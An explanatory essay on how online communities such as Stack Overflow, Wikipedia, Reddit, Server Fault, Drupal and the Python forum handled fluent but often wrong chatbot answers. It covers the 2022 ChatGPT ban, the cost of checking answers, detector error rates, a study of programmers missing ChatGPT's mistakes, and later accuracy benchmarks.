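# What online communities learned from policing plausible but wrong machine-written answers

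## How online communities check answers, and what fluent machine text changed

Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Reddit let almost anyone publish and rely on other users to find the mistakes afterwards. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers, Wikipedia is an encyclopedia open to any editor, and Reddit is a collection of many thousands of discussion forums. Unpaid volunteers do most of the checking on all three. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce similar text. Volunteers soon encountered machine-written text, meaning text that a language model produced wholly or mainly, whoever posts it. These posts read well, took seconds to produce and could easily be wrong, which strained checking habits developed for human authors.

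### Votes, ticks and flags

Stack Overflow was the first site of Stack Exchange, a network that also covers cooking, mathematics and more than a hundred other subjects. Somebody posts a question, others answer it, and users who have earned a little reputation (points for contributions that other people liked) vote the answers up or down. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and answers with higher scores appear nearer the top. According to Stack Overflow's help page on voting, this is how good content rises and incorrect content falls. On the same page, the site recommends upvoting to thank an author for their time and effort, so a score reflects both gratitude and judgements about correctness.

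The asker can also mark one answer as accepted, which puts a tick beside it. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the tick means only that the answer worked for the asker, who may never come back to move it when a better answer arrives. Voters can prefer a different answer, and the site awards a "Populist" badge for one that scores more than double an accepted answer whose own score is above 10. Stack Overflow (2026) counted 21 winners in February 2026.

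*RAG-Reflect* (2026), a paper on automatic code maintenance, describes users commenting on answers to point out inaccuracies and warn that code is out of date. But a comment doesn't change the answer's score, so a reader who copies code from the top answer can miss the warning below it.

Each site also elects volunteer moderators, whom Stack Overflow's *Who are the site moderators, and what is their role here?* calls "human exception handlers". A single moderator's vote can delete a post, and moderators can suspend users. Their most common task is to follow up on flags, which anyone with 15 points of reputation can raise. *What is the "not an answer" flag and what is its purpose?* explains that a "not an answer" flag normally sends a post to a review queue for experienced users first, and that on Stack Overflow moderators can act on the flag only after an hour. By convention, users don't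 flag an answer for being wrong, because they can downvote it or comment on it instead. Moderators mostly left correctness to the voters until December 2022, when Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers and moderators had to start judging whether ChatGPT had written a post.

In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed data from 250 Stack Exchange communities, with 23 million votes cast between 2009 and 2014. They recorded the state of each answer just before someone voted for it or accepted it, then used a regression to see which features were associated with being chosen. The two that mattered most were the answer's position on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question. The author's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the prose mattered little. Position and word share mattered more when a question had more answers,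 and more for askers than for voters. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it, although the answer itself had not changed.

Burghardt and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of these shortcuts from that of quality, since a long answer near the top may be there because it is good. Still, a language model can easily write an answer with a high word share.

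Voting also depends on participation, and Stack Overflow now gets very few new questions for anyone to vote on. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German trade site's report on the network's public data, gives 207,169 new questions in March 2014, 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. Nearly half of that fall came before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't explain all of it. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's reply that developers now bring harder questions and visit the site to verify answers they got from AI. If so, readers now do some of the checking themselves, by comparing a chatbot's answer with the human answers on the site.

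### Sources on Wikipedia, rules on Reddit

Wikipedia's articles have no scores. An edit to most articles goes live at once, and any other editor can revert it (restore the earlier version). Editors who keep reverting each other are supposed to take the argument to the article's talk page. Automatic programs undo some crude vandalism faster than a person could.

Communities catch subtler errors mainly through citations. Wikipedia's verifiability policy calls for published sources, and since 2006 editors have marked unsourced statements with the tag "citation needed". A reader who knows nothing about medieval Hungary can check a sentence about it by opening the cited source and seeing whether it supports the sentence. This can take several minutes, while a glance at the footnote shows only that someone typed a reference.

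Reddit users create the site's forums, called subreddits, and moderate them without pay. According to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Reddit's employees enforce a site-wide policy, each subreddit's moderators enforce its own rules, and members vote posts up or down, which controls how visible they are. Many posts reach the moderators through reports from members or through AutoModerator, a tool that catches posts matching preset patterns. All of these posts go into one queue. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes how a moderator decides whether each item in the queue breaks a rule.

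A post can follow every rule and still be wrong. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) sorted the rules of thousands of subreddits by topic and put low-quality posts in the same category as spam, reposts and off-topic posts. One investing forum, whose rules appear in *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023), removes posts for "missing context or effort". A moderator can enforce that rule without knowing whether a stock tip is sound, as long as the text shows how much effort went into it.

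### Why good prose used to count as evidence

For a long time, effort showed in writing. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) say that writing has an evidentiary function when it reveals something about the writer that readers can't observe directly. This works because the text takes more effort to produce for a person who lacks that quality. Someone who had never configured a mail server could write four orderly paragraphs about configuring one, with commands and file paths, but only after a long evening of reading, and few people would bother.

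To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half the people answering a question know the subject, and that 80% of those who know it and 20% of those who don't write detailed, tidy answers. Four out of five tidy answers then come from people who know the subject, so a reader who trusts tidiness does fairly well. If everyone gets a chatbot and 95% of both groups post tidy answers, only half of the tidy answers come from people who know the subject. That is the same share as among everyone who answers, so tidiness no longer helps the reader judge who knows the subject.

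*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) collects studies in which readers found online text more credible when it had proper grammar and clear structure, and less credible when it had spelling mistakes. Voting data from Stack Exchange only partly fit these findings, because votes correlated with an answer's length relative to the other answers but hardly with its readability.

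The clearest measurement of the cue losing its value comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert scored how closely each proposal fitted the job posting. Before language models came into wide use, a one-standard-deviation improvement in fit raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to care about fit, because it predicted effort, which in turn predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. After the models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for well-fitted proposals fell sharply, and fit no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-fitted ones had taken less effort.

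Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined preprints posted up to June 2024 and estimated from word frequencies which abstracts a language model had helped to write. More complex prose went with a lower chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among the assisted papers, but a higher chance among the rest. Reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The result is a correlation, it relies on an imperfect method of detecting AI use, and it concerns models that are now several generations old. Still, it suggests that polished prose can stop being a sign of quality and even become a sign of poor work.

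People are slow to adjust to generative AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that readers still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite its wide use. Honest writers can also suffer. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that the mere availability of AI can weaken a text as evidence even when its writer did not use it, so a person who did spend the long evening on the mail server may get no credit for it.

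### Who wrote it, and is it right?

A person who doesn't know the subject can still paste in a correct answer, so whether a person or a model wrote a post (the authorship question) is separate from whether what it says is true (the correctness question).

A beginner might ask how to remove duplicates from a list in the programming language Python while keeping the items in their original order, and receive four answers.

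- Human and right: a programmer types `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` and nothing else. This works in current versions of Python.
- Human and wrong: another programmer suggests `list(set(items))` from memory, forgetting that a set does not keep order.
- Machine and right: a user pastes in a chatbot's reply, which gives the `dict.fromkeys` line and correctly explains that Python dictionaries have kept insertion order since version 3.7.
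- Machine and wrong: a user pastes in a reply with headings and a worked example, which recommends `list(set(items))` on the ground that *sets* have kept insertion order since version 3.7. The true fact about dictionaries has slipped across to sets. If the beginner tries it on the numbers 1, 2, 2, 3, the output comes out in order and seems to confirm it.

With perfect enforcement, a ban on machine-written text and a rule against wrong answers would treat the four like this:

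| Answer | Ban on machine-written text | Rule against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human and right | stays | stays |
| Human and wrong | stays | removed |
| Machine and right | removed | stays |
| Machine and wrong | removed | removed |

A rule about effort, like the investing forum's, matches neither column. It would probably prohibit the correct answer that is just a line of code and allow the illustrated answer that is wrong.

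A rule against wrong answers targets what hurts the beginner, but someone who knows Python well enough has to check every post, and a fluent wrong answer can take far longer to refute than to generate. A ban on machine-written answers is meant to avoid that work, but it saves labour only if moderators can tell whether a machine wrote an answer with less effort than it takes to check the answer. How well a ban substitutes for checking also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If 70 of 100 machine-written answers are wrong, a perfectly enforced ban removes 70 wrong answers and 30 right ones; if 10 are wrong, it removes 10 wrong answers and 90 right ones. The error rate has changed with every generation of models, while the text of a ban can stay the same for years.

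### Three ways to count mistakes about authorship

Moderators who try to settle it use their own eye for the style or a detector, which is software that estimates whether a text is machine-written. Either can go wrong in two directions, and three fractions describe how often:

- False positive rate = human-written texts flagged as machine-written / all human-written texts.
- False negative rate = machine-written texts not flagged / all machine-written texts.
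- Share of wrong flags = human-written texts flagged / all texts flagged.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, because both count wrongly flagged texts. The false positive rate divides that count by all human-written texts, which gives the chance that an honest writer's text will be flagged. The share of wrong flags divides it by all flagged texts, which gives the chance that a person wrote the flagged post a moderator is looking at. This share depends on how common machine-written text is on the site. On a forum where nobody uses a language model, every flag is wrong, however low the false positive rate. Stack Exchange and its moderators argued over this arithmetic in 2023.

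Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show the beginner whether an answer was correct. It would have flagged the correct explanation of dictionaries along with the false one about sets, and let through the mistake a person wrote.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers face the problem of checking answers on a larger scale. They hope to solve it with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot easily judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term through two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*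 (2026), supervision becomes difficult when a system works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. One proposed remedy is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judges the arguments.

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, posts on question-and-answer sites were arriving faster than volunteers could check them. The asker, who had the most direct say over an answer, was usually a non-expert who could not reliably have produced the correct one without help. Expertise on these sites is also divided among commenters. One knows that a function is obsolete, another that a command fails on Windows, and perhaps nobody can vouch for the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy in a similar situation, using people who can only rule out particular wrong answers.

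Such real cases are scarce elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented use of scalable oversight protocols in production at the leading AI companies, and its authors knew of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. The volunteers had to improvise this kind of oversight in public, and they left a record of their rules, arguments and reversals.

The four Python answers show a limit of the comparison. A website can ban all machine-written text and then check whether a machine wrote an answer instead of whether the answer is correct. Someone supervising an AI system already knows that a machine wrote the answer, and still has to judge whether it is correct, which is harder.

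## Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 5 December, Stack Overflow's moderators banned users from posting text written with it. They said that people had already posted thousands of ChatGPT answers and that the site's volunteers could not keep up. They called the ban temporary and said they would discuss a final policy with staff and users. According to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*, the ban covered every part of the site except the "about me" texts in user profiles.

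### What the moderators objected to

ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* quotes much of the announcement. The moderators thought ChatGPT was wrong too often for its answers to be worth hosting, but they gave no figure. The following year, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) found errors in 52% of the ChatGPT answers it examined, and *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023) rated ChatGPT's answers below human ones on every aspect it considered. Both studies tested the ChatGPT of that time, so their results can't be used to judge current models.

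The moderators' main complaint was that ChatGPT's wrong answers "typically look like they might be good" and that anyone could produce them with almost no effort. A high error rate alone would hardly have called for a new rule, since people post wrong answers too and voters deal with them. OpenAI had warned on its website that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The company said this was hard to fix because its training process had no source of truth, and a model trained to be more cautious would decline questions it could answer correctly.

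The moderators also objected that many posters lacked "the expertise or willingness to verify" an answer before posting it. Posters who paste in an unread answer skip even the thought that writing one by hand requires, and leave all of the checking to other people. The moderators wrote that finding the fault often took a detailed read by someone who knew something about the subject.

### The cost of checking

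The moderators' immediate aim was to cut the number of ChatGPT posts. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* quotes their explanation from The Verge: "we need the volume of these posts to reduce".

Suppose it takes one minute to get an answer from ChatGPT and paste it in, but an expert needs 15 minutes to check it and explain any errors. If the site has 200 reviewers who each spend half an hour a day on this, they can check 400 answers a day. If 100 users each spend ten minutes a day pasting in ChatGPT answers, they post 1,000 a day. The backlog then grows by 600 answers a day, reaching 4,200 after a week and 18,000 after thirty days.

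More generally, if users post *p* answers a day, *R* reviewers give *m* minutes a day each, and one check takes *c* minutes, then after *t* days

backlog = *t* × (*p* − *R* × *m* / *c*)

as long as *p* is the larger of the two terms in the brackets. Keeping up with 1,000 answers a day would take 500 reviewers. Before ChatGPT, the same 100 users might have needed 20 minutes to write an answer by hand. Their ten minutes a day would then have produced 50 answers between them, and the reviewers would have had time to spare.

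The formula leaves out the error rate because a reviewer has to spend the 15 minutes before knowing whether the answer is right. This is a good reason to ban correct ChatGPT answers along with the wrong ones. Exempting correct answers would have required someone to check every answer, and the volunteers had no time for that. The moderators openly accepted losing correct answers, and Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes their warning that sanctions would follow "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable".

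Those sanctions fell on users, and moderators said they were meant to stop those users from continuing to post. Suspending users also takes less time than deleting posts. If a moderator can recognise ChatGPT's style in two minutes, deleting the 1,000 posts takes 2,000 minutes, and the same again the next day. Checking five posts from each of the 100 users and suspending them all takes 1,000 minutes, and doesn't have to be repeated until they open new accounts. Five posts by one person also give a moderator more evidence than a single post does.

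But wrongly suspending an honest writer does more harm than wrongly deleting a post, because the writer loses the use of the account rather than a single answer. The announcement applied to any user "believed to have used ChatGPT", so the risk to honest writers depended heavily on how accurate those beliefs were.

### Measuring the ban's effects

*Unraveling the Impact*, a paper by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues in *Information Systems Research*, tried to measure the ban's effects. It used difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in a place with a new policy and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar place without it. The paper compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a subreddit for programming questions. If the average answer grew by 12 words on Stack Overflow and by 2 words on AskProgramming (invented numbers), the method would attribute 10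 words of the growth to the ban. This is valid only if the two sites would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

Relative to the subreddit, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more positive in tone, used more complex language, and received more upvotes. The researchers found no discernible effect on the questions themselves. Users posted fewer questions and answers after the ban, and a supplementary analysis suggests that the number of first-time contributors fell.

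Borwankar and colleagues attribute the change in the answers to signalling, meaning that contributors work harder to show they know the subject themselves when a site restricts AI-generated content. They found direct evidence of this in an experiment where 440 participants responded to a described scenario. They also checked their results against Italy's temporary nationwide ban on ChatGPT in 2023.

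The study measured style, votes and counts of posts, so it does not show whether the ban reduced the number of wrong answers, as the moderators wanted. Upvotes are a weak measure of correctness here, because Burghardt and colleagues found that voters on these sites favour answers that take up a larger share of the words on the page. Longer answers might have gained votes for that reason alone.

A bigger difficulty is that the ban came five days after ChatGPT's release, so comparing Stack Overflow before and after the ban is almost the same as comparing it before and after ChatGPT. Subtracting the change on Reddit removes the chatbot's own influence only if ChatGPT affected both sites equally. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that it did. The paper fitted causal regression models to two years of Stack Overflow data and attributed longer answers, longer questions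 and harder questions to ChatGPT itself.

Part of the change may come from ChatGPT answers that moderators missed. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* found ChatGPT's answers significantly more positive in sentiment than human ones, so undetected machine-written answers would also have made the site's prose more positive. The mix of people posting may also have changed. If newcomers who used to write short, hasty answers stopped posting, the average answer would get longer without anyone writing differently. The 440-person experiment makes the signalling explanation plausible, but it can't show how much of the change on Stack Overflow came from signalling.

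### Communities that chose other rules

Server Fault, Stack Exchange's site for people who run servers and networks, allows machine-written text if the poster cites it. Under the rule as of November 2025, posters must mark which passages came from an AI tool, including any they have paraphrased, and name the tool. Uncited machine text will probably be deleted, along with the reputation it earned, and moderators may suspend users who keep posting it. The citations are meant to let readers decide how far to trust a passage, or skip it if they have already asked a chatbot. Someone who posts a lot of cited machine text in a short time can still violate the code of conduct.

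When posters honestly cite ChatGPT, moderators don't have to work out whether a machine wrote the answer. But users who want reputation have an obvious reason to leave the citation out, and moderators then have to recognise the text by eye, just as they do under a ban. Even with a citation, someone still has to spend 15 minutes checking whether the answer is right.

Users of the Python language's discussion forum weighed both approaches in the thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*. Most early commenters wanted a ban, though several doubted that anyone could enforce one. An OpenAI employee supported the idea but asked people to be careful with accusations. In the employee's opinion, ChatGPT had not written most of the odd-looking code that others had sent in as suspected ChatGPT output, and confused beginners have always written strange code. Another participant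 admitted to having just wrongly accused someone on Stack Overflow. By mid-2023 one member thought opinion had roughly settled on a milder rule that users should disclose the source of any substantial text they did not write and check it for basic accuracy, which would also have covered ordinary plagiarism. The member had drafted a policy but held it back, partly because some people opposed any use of language models on the forum.

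The forum's moderators also discovered that the user whose ChatGPT answer had started the thread was a spammer. Spammers have a reason to post harmless-looking answers, because a few of them help lift the limits that such forums place on links from new accounts. A chatbot can write these answers in seconds.

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, made posters responsible for checking AI-generated answers. Its rules for community discussions, quoted later in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, permit them if the poster reads and revises them, uses their own expertise to verify that they work, and takes responsibility for the result. In the invented example, 15 minutes of checking per answer would cut the 100 users' output from 1,000 answers a day to about 60, which the reviewers could easily handle. But reviewers can't see whether a poster actually checked an answer.

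Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, ended up treating answers more strictly than code. In *Do we need a policy on AI-generated content*, the site moderator gisle reported finding three apparent ChatGPT answers in the support forums in one morning. Gisle argued that deleting posts and banning people amounts to censorship, so it should follow a written rule rather than one moderator's opinion. The contributor catch was unsure at first that a new rule was needed, since moderators could already ban people for posting worthless text, whatever had produced it. Catch later spent more than an hour puzzling over a proposed code change before learning that a language model had written all of it, nobody had reviewed it, and the submitter had disclosed none of this. Catch then argued for compulsory disclosure.

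Drupal's support forums now tell users not to answer questions with AI, for much the same reasons as Stack Overflow's moderators gave. For code, the project's 2026 policy allows AI, but contributors must disclose any significant use, even if they have carefully reviewed the output, and explain their work when a reviewer asks. Answering "The AI wrote it" is grounds for closing the contribution immediately. Asking for an explanation takes the reviewer little effort and leaves the work to the contributor, although the contributor can get the explanation from a chatbot too.

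### Stack Overflow in 2026

The temporary ban has lasted for years. In 2023 the company stopped moderators from enforcing it in most cases, and many of them went on strike, but DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, published in January 2026 or earlier, describes the ban as still in place. According to DevClass, the site's help page gives different reasons for it from those of 2022: users expect a person to have written the answer, AI tools can't reliably cite their sources, and anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can easily get one elsewhere.

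People have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. KIberblick reports 17,915 new questions in December 2024, 4,166 in December 2025, 1,705 in June 2026 and 969 in September. The public database behind these figures leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably even steeper.

Chatbots clearly caused some of the decline, but the best estimate covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* describes research by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms where access to ChatGPT was restricted. They found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to those platforms in that period. A 25% drop from the roughly 109,000 questions asked in November 2022 would be about 27,000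 fewer a month. By September 2026, the monthly count had fallen by 108,000.

Evidence about the later years is more circumstantial. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) compares the company's annual surveys, in which the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions, as Slashdot reports. More than 30,000 people took that survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), but they chose to take part, so they may not be typical of developers.

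Visits to the site had also been falling since January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, according to the web traffic figures in VentureBeat's *Is ChatGPT domination hitting Stack Overflow*. Many commenters quoted by KIberblick blame the site's culture, in which regulars quickly closed questions as duplicates and treated beginners harshly. That may well explain much of the early decline, but it is a poor explanation for the later one, because the number of questions took more than eight years to fall by nearly half and then less than four to fall by another 99%. The ban may have put off a few newcomers, if Borwankar and colleagues are right about first-time contributors.

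The company has meanwhile looked for ways to publish machine-written answers after some checking. Its Answer Assistant experiment, which DevClass describes, started on three small Stack Exchange sites, Arts and Crafts, Raspberry Pi and User Experience. An AI-generated answer stays hidden until users with at least 50 points of reputation have verified and edited it, and then appears under the name of an answer bot. Readers can therefore tell that a machine wrote it, and unchecked answers don't mislead them. Users' early response was largely negative. A reputation of 50 is a low threshold, and it doesn't show that someone knows the subject of the question.

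In June 2026 the company opened a public test of Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate service for AI programs that write code. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) explains how it works. An agent searches the service's existing posts before starting a task. If it finds nothing and then solves the problem itself, it drafts a post, which its human operator reviews before publication. Other AI agents check the code for correctness, and agents and developers who later try the solution report whether it worked. Each agent's access is tied to its operator's Stack Overflow account, so there is a person to hold responsible.

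### The reasons of 2022, four years later

Models now get far more programming questions right than ChatGPT did in 2022, which weakens the moderators' first reason for the ban. This improvement may matter less on Stack Overflow than elsewhere. If the company is right that developers now bring it harder questions, models are more likely to fail on the questions asked there, and an error rate measured on ordinary programming questions would be too low for the site.

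Fewer errors also don't reduce the time it takes to check answers. The table uses the earlier invented example of 1,000 machine-written answers that each take 15 minutes to check.

| Wrong answers among 1,000 | Total minutes of checking | Minutes per wrong answer found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 150 |
| 20 | 15,000 | 750 |

At the 2% error rate in the last row, an expert would need twelve and a half hours to find one mistake, and probably longer if the remaining mistakes are subtle. Few volunteers would keep that up. But a ban at that rate would delete mostly correct answers, and readers would be worse off if people answering the same questions were wrong more than 2% of the time. The case for banning machine-written answers because they are often wrong is therefore much weaker than it was.

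The volume of posts has also fallen. The site received 969 questions in September, about 32 a day. Checking one machine-written answer to each would take eight hours a day, or half an hour from each of 16 reviewers. But someone could still use an agent to post answers to the site's millions of old questions. The number of reviewers may also be shrinking. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study by Kenny Ching, who followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

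Some people still post answers they haven't checked, even though models have improved. Software can now do part of the checking by running the code, as the new service for agents does. But a program can pass a simple test and still be wrong, like the set-based code in the earlier Python example.

The help page's point that people can get a chatbot's answer elsewhere does not depend on how often chatbots are wrong, and it has become stronger since 2022. Someone who posts a question in late 2026 has quite likely asked a chatbot already, and a pasted reply from a similar model may only repeat the advice that didn't help.

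## The study of programmers judging ChatGPT answers

Stack Overflow's moderators had no measurements when they complained that ChatGPT's wrong answers looked good. *Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) checked how often ChatGPT was wrong on the site's questions, then had programmers try to spot the wrong answers. The final version, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, was presented at a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and is the source of the 52% error rate mentioned earlier.

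### Checking 517 answers

The researchers took 517 questions from Stack Overflow's March 2023 data release. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of popular, average and little-viewed questions, and of questions from before and after ChatGPT's release. They also balanced conceptual questions, how-to questions and requests for help with faulty code. Every question had an accepted answer. The researchers pasted each one into the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and kept the first reply.

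Two of the researchers then labelled the replies sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted answers, official documentation and tutorials. They practised on small batches until they mostly agreed, with Fleiss's kappa rising from 0.45 to 0.83 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce). They then split the remaining replies between them. The labelling took 216 hours, or about 25 minutes per reply, which included judging other qualities such as wordiness.

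The researchers counted an answer as incorrect if it contained any error, even a single misused term, so the 52% could include answers that would have helped the asker. The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT made more mistakes than people do, because the researchers used the accepted human answers as a standard and did not grade them the same way.

ChatGPT did better on questions that its training data probably covered well. It made errors in 45% of its answers to popular questions and 58% of its answers to the least viewed ones. The error rate was 47% for questions from before its release and 58% for later ones. The type of question made no significant difference. People with obscure or very new problems were therefore more likely to get an answer with errors, and they have the fewest other places to check it.

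### Wrong code that runs

When ChatGPT's answers were wrong, it had most often misunderstood the question. These conceptual errors occurred in 54% of the wrong answers, factual errors in 36%, errors in code in 28% and wrong terminology in 12%. Some answers contained several kinds. In one case, a web page did not show its file upload box, and ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and server settings. The human answer identified the fault, a missing label in the page's code.

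Of the errors in code, 48% were faulty logic, 39% were misused or nonexistent functions, and 11% were missing pieces. Only 2% were syntax errors, which are mistakes in the programming language's grammar, such as a missing bracket. These are the easiest to notice because they usually stop the program from running and produce an error message that identifies the line.

Logical errors can be much harder to see. A beginner's C++ program stored ten numbers at positions 0 to 9. It repeatedly asked for a position and a new value, and was supposed to stop if the position was out of range, but it crashed instead. Before storing a value, the program tested `i>=0||i<10`, meaning "at least 0 or less than 10". That is true of every number, so entering 12 made the program write outside its storage. The test needed `&&` ("and") instead of `||` ("or").

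ChatGPT blamed a later test, `i<0||i>=10`, which correctly ended the program when the position was out of range. It recommended changing this test to `i<0&&i>=10`. No number is both below 0 and at least 10, so the change would remove the program's only way of stopping and leave in place the fault that made it crash. ChatGPT even mentioned in its explanation that the new condition was impossible to meet. Yet someone who tries the new version with position 3 will see it work.

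Syntax errors were probably rare because nearly all the code a model learns from follows the grammar of its language. But `||` and `&&` are both grammatical, and choosing between them requires working out what the particular program does. Kabir and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT was bad at this, partly because it wrote code piece by piece and could not predict what would happen when the code ran.

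Judging answers by surface flaws such as broken syntax gives a reader almost no protection. About 269 of the 517 answers were wrong, and about 75 of those had errors in their code. If 2% of those 75 had syntax errors, that is one or two answers. A reader who rejected every answer with broken syntax and believed the rest would still believe about 267 wrong answers. About 52% of the answers they believed would be wrong, the same share as if they had believed all 517.

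### Twelve programmers and twenty minutes

For the second part of the study, the researchers recruited seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer. Each had 20 minutes for up to eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in random order with the same formatting. They rated both, chose the one they preferred and guessed which was ChatGPT's. They could run code, search the web and read documentation, but couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. On average they got through about five questions, spending roughly four minutes on each.

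The programmers as a group noticed that the human answers were better, rating them an average of 4.41 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time, but they chose ChatGPT's the rest of the time and failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers.

Participants preferred a ChatGPT answer roughly 20 times, and 77% of the answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so choosing among them at random would have given about 63%. The difference is between 15 wrong answers and 12 or 13, which could easily be luck. Still, participants who liked a ChatGPT answer were evidently not picking out the correct ones.

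The programmers were better at identifying which answer came from ChatGPT, guessing correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ten of the 12 mentioned the style of language, such as its formality, and seven mentioned length. Five had noticed strange errors that they didn't expect from a person. Moderators have a harder job, since they usually judge a single post without a human answer to the same question beside it.

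When the researchers asked why they had missed errors, seven participants said that the explanations seemed logical and insightful and the solutions were thorough and easy to read. One said of ChatGPT's writing, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". A separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers may partly explain this impression. ChatGPT used explanatory words, like "because", 24% more often than people did and tentative words, like "perhaps", 10% less often. People warned more often about the side effects of a solution.

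Participants often missed errors that could be found only by running the code or reading long documentation. Everyone had tested code from at least one answer, so they knew how, but they could not test everything in four minutes per pair.

Six participants blamed their lack of expertise for missing errors. The researchers found no significant relationship between how familiar participants said they were with the topic and whether they missed errors, but the sample of judgements was so small that a real relationship could easily have been overlooked.

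The 39% is a rough figure for the same reason, and it's hard to say whether it is too high or too low. A programmer with a real problem may spend a whole evening on one answer and will eventually find out whether the code works. But participants knew they had to judge correctness and had a good human answer for comparison, while someone who asks a chatbot at home has neither advantage.

The study's main results also cover only GPT-3.5. The researchers gave GPT-4, then the newer model, 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. If GPT-4 had failed at the same rate on all the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, it would have been wrong on at least 37% of the full set, but 21 questions are too few for a reliable estimate.

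### Accuracy of newer models

Later studies used different questions, grading and models, so their results aren't a direct update of the 52% figure. Together they show large improvements on self-contained questions and smaller ones on questions about a particular project.

*CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that models are 70–83% accurate on questions like Stack Overflow's. Kim and colleagues then tested six models, from early 2025 or before, on questions that people had asked about real software projects on GitHub. For projects created after October 2024, the models gave fully correct help only 7–16% of the time. Another model graded the solutions, which had to meet all of the original asker's needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the six, scored 74% on artificial projects with better documentation and familiar versions of other software. Kim and colleagues concluded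 that the main difficulty was software that had changed since the models were trained.

ChatGPT's weakness on newer questions in 2023 may be shrinking in more recent models. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 data-science tasks based on Stack Overflow questions. GPT-5.4 passed 68% of those from before June 2024 and 60% of later ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61% and 60%. Only 96 tasks were from the later period, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

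Under strict grading, even good models of 2025 often made false statements. Mohammad, Ayad and colleagues (2026) collected 15 questions for *RubberDuckBench* from programmers' discussions of code in real projects and spent about 12 hours on the grading scheme for each. Grok 4 did best of the 20 models, with 69% of the points. The best models answered at most two of the 15 questions completely correctly in every trial. On average, 58% of a model's responses contained something false, although this figure includes weaker models.

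*Between the Commits*, a September 2026 study of a program written entirely by AI, found at least one inaccuracy in roughly one in four or five of the replies that Anthropic's model Claude gave during the work. That is less than half the rate for ChatGPT in 2023 by a similar standard, but it comes from a single project. Claude was right 94% of the time when reporting or verifying a fact and 89% when diagnosing the cause of a problem, but only 79% when proposing a fix.

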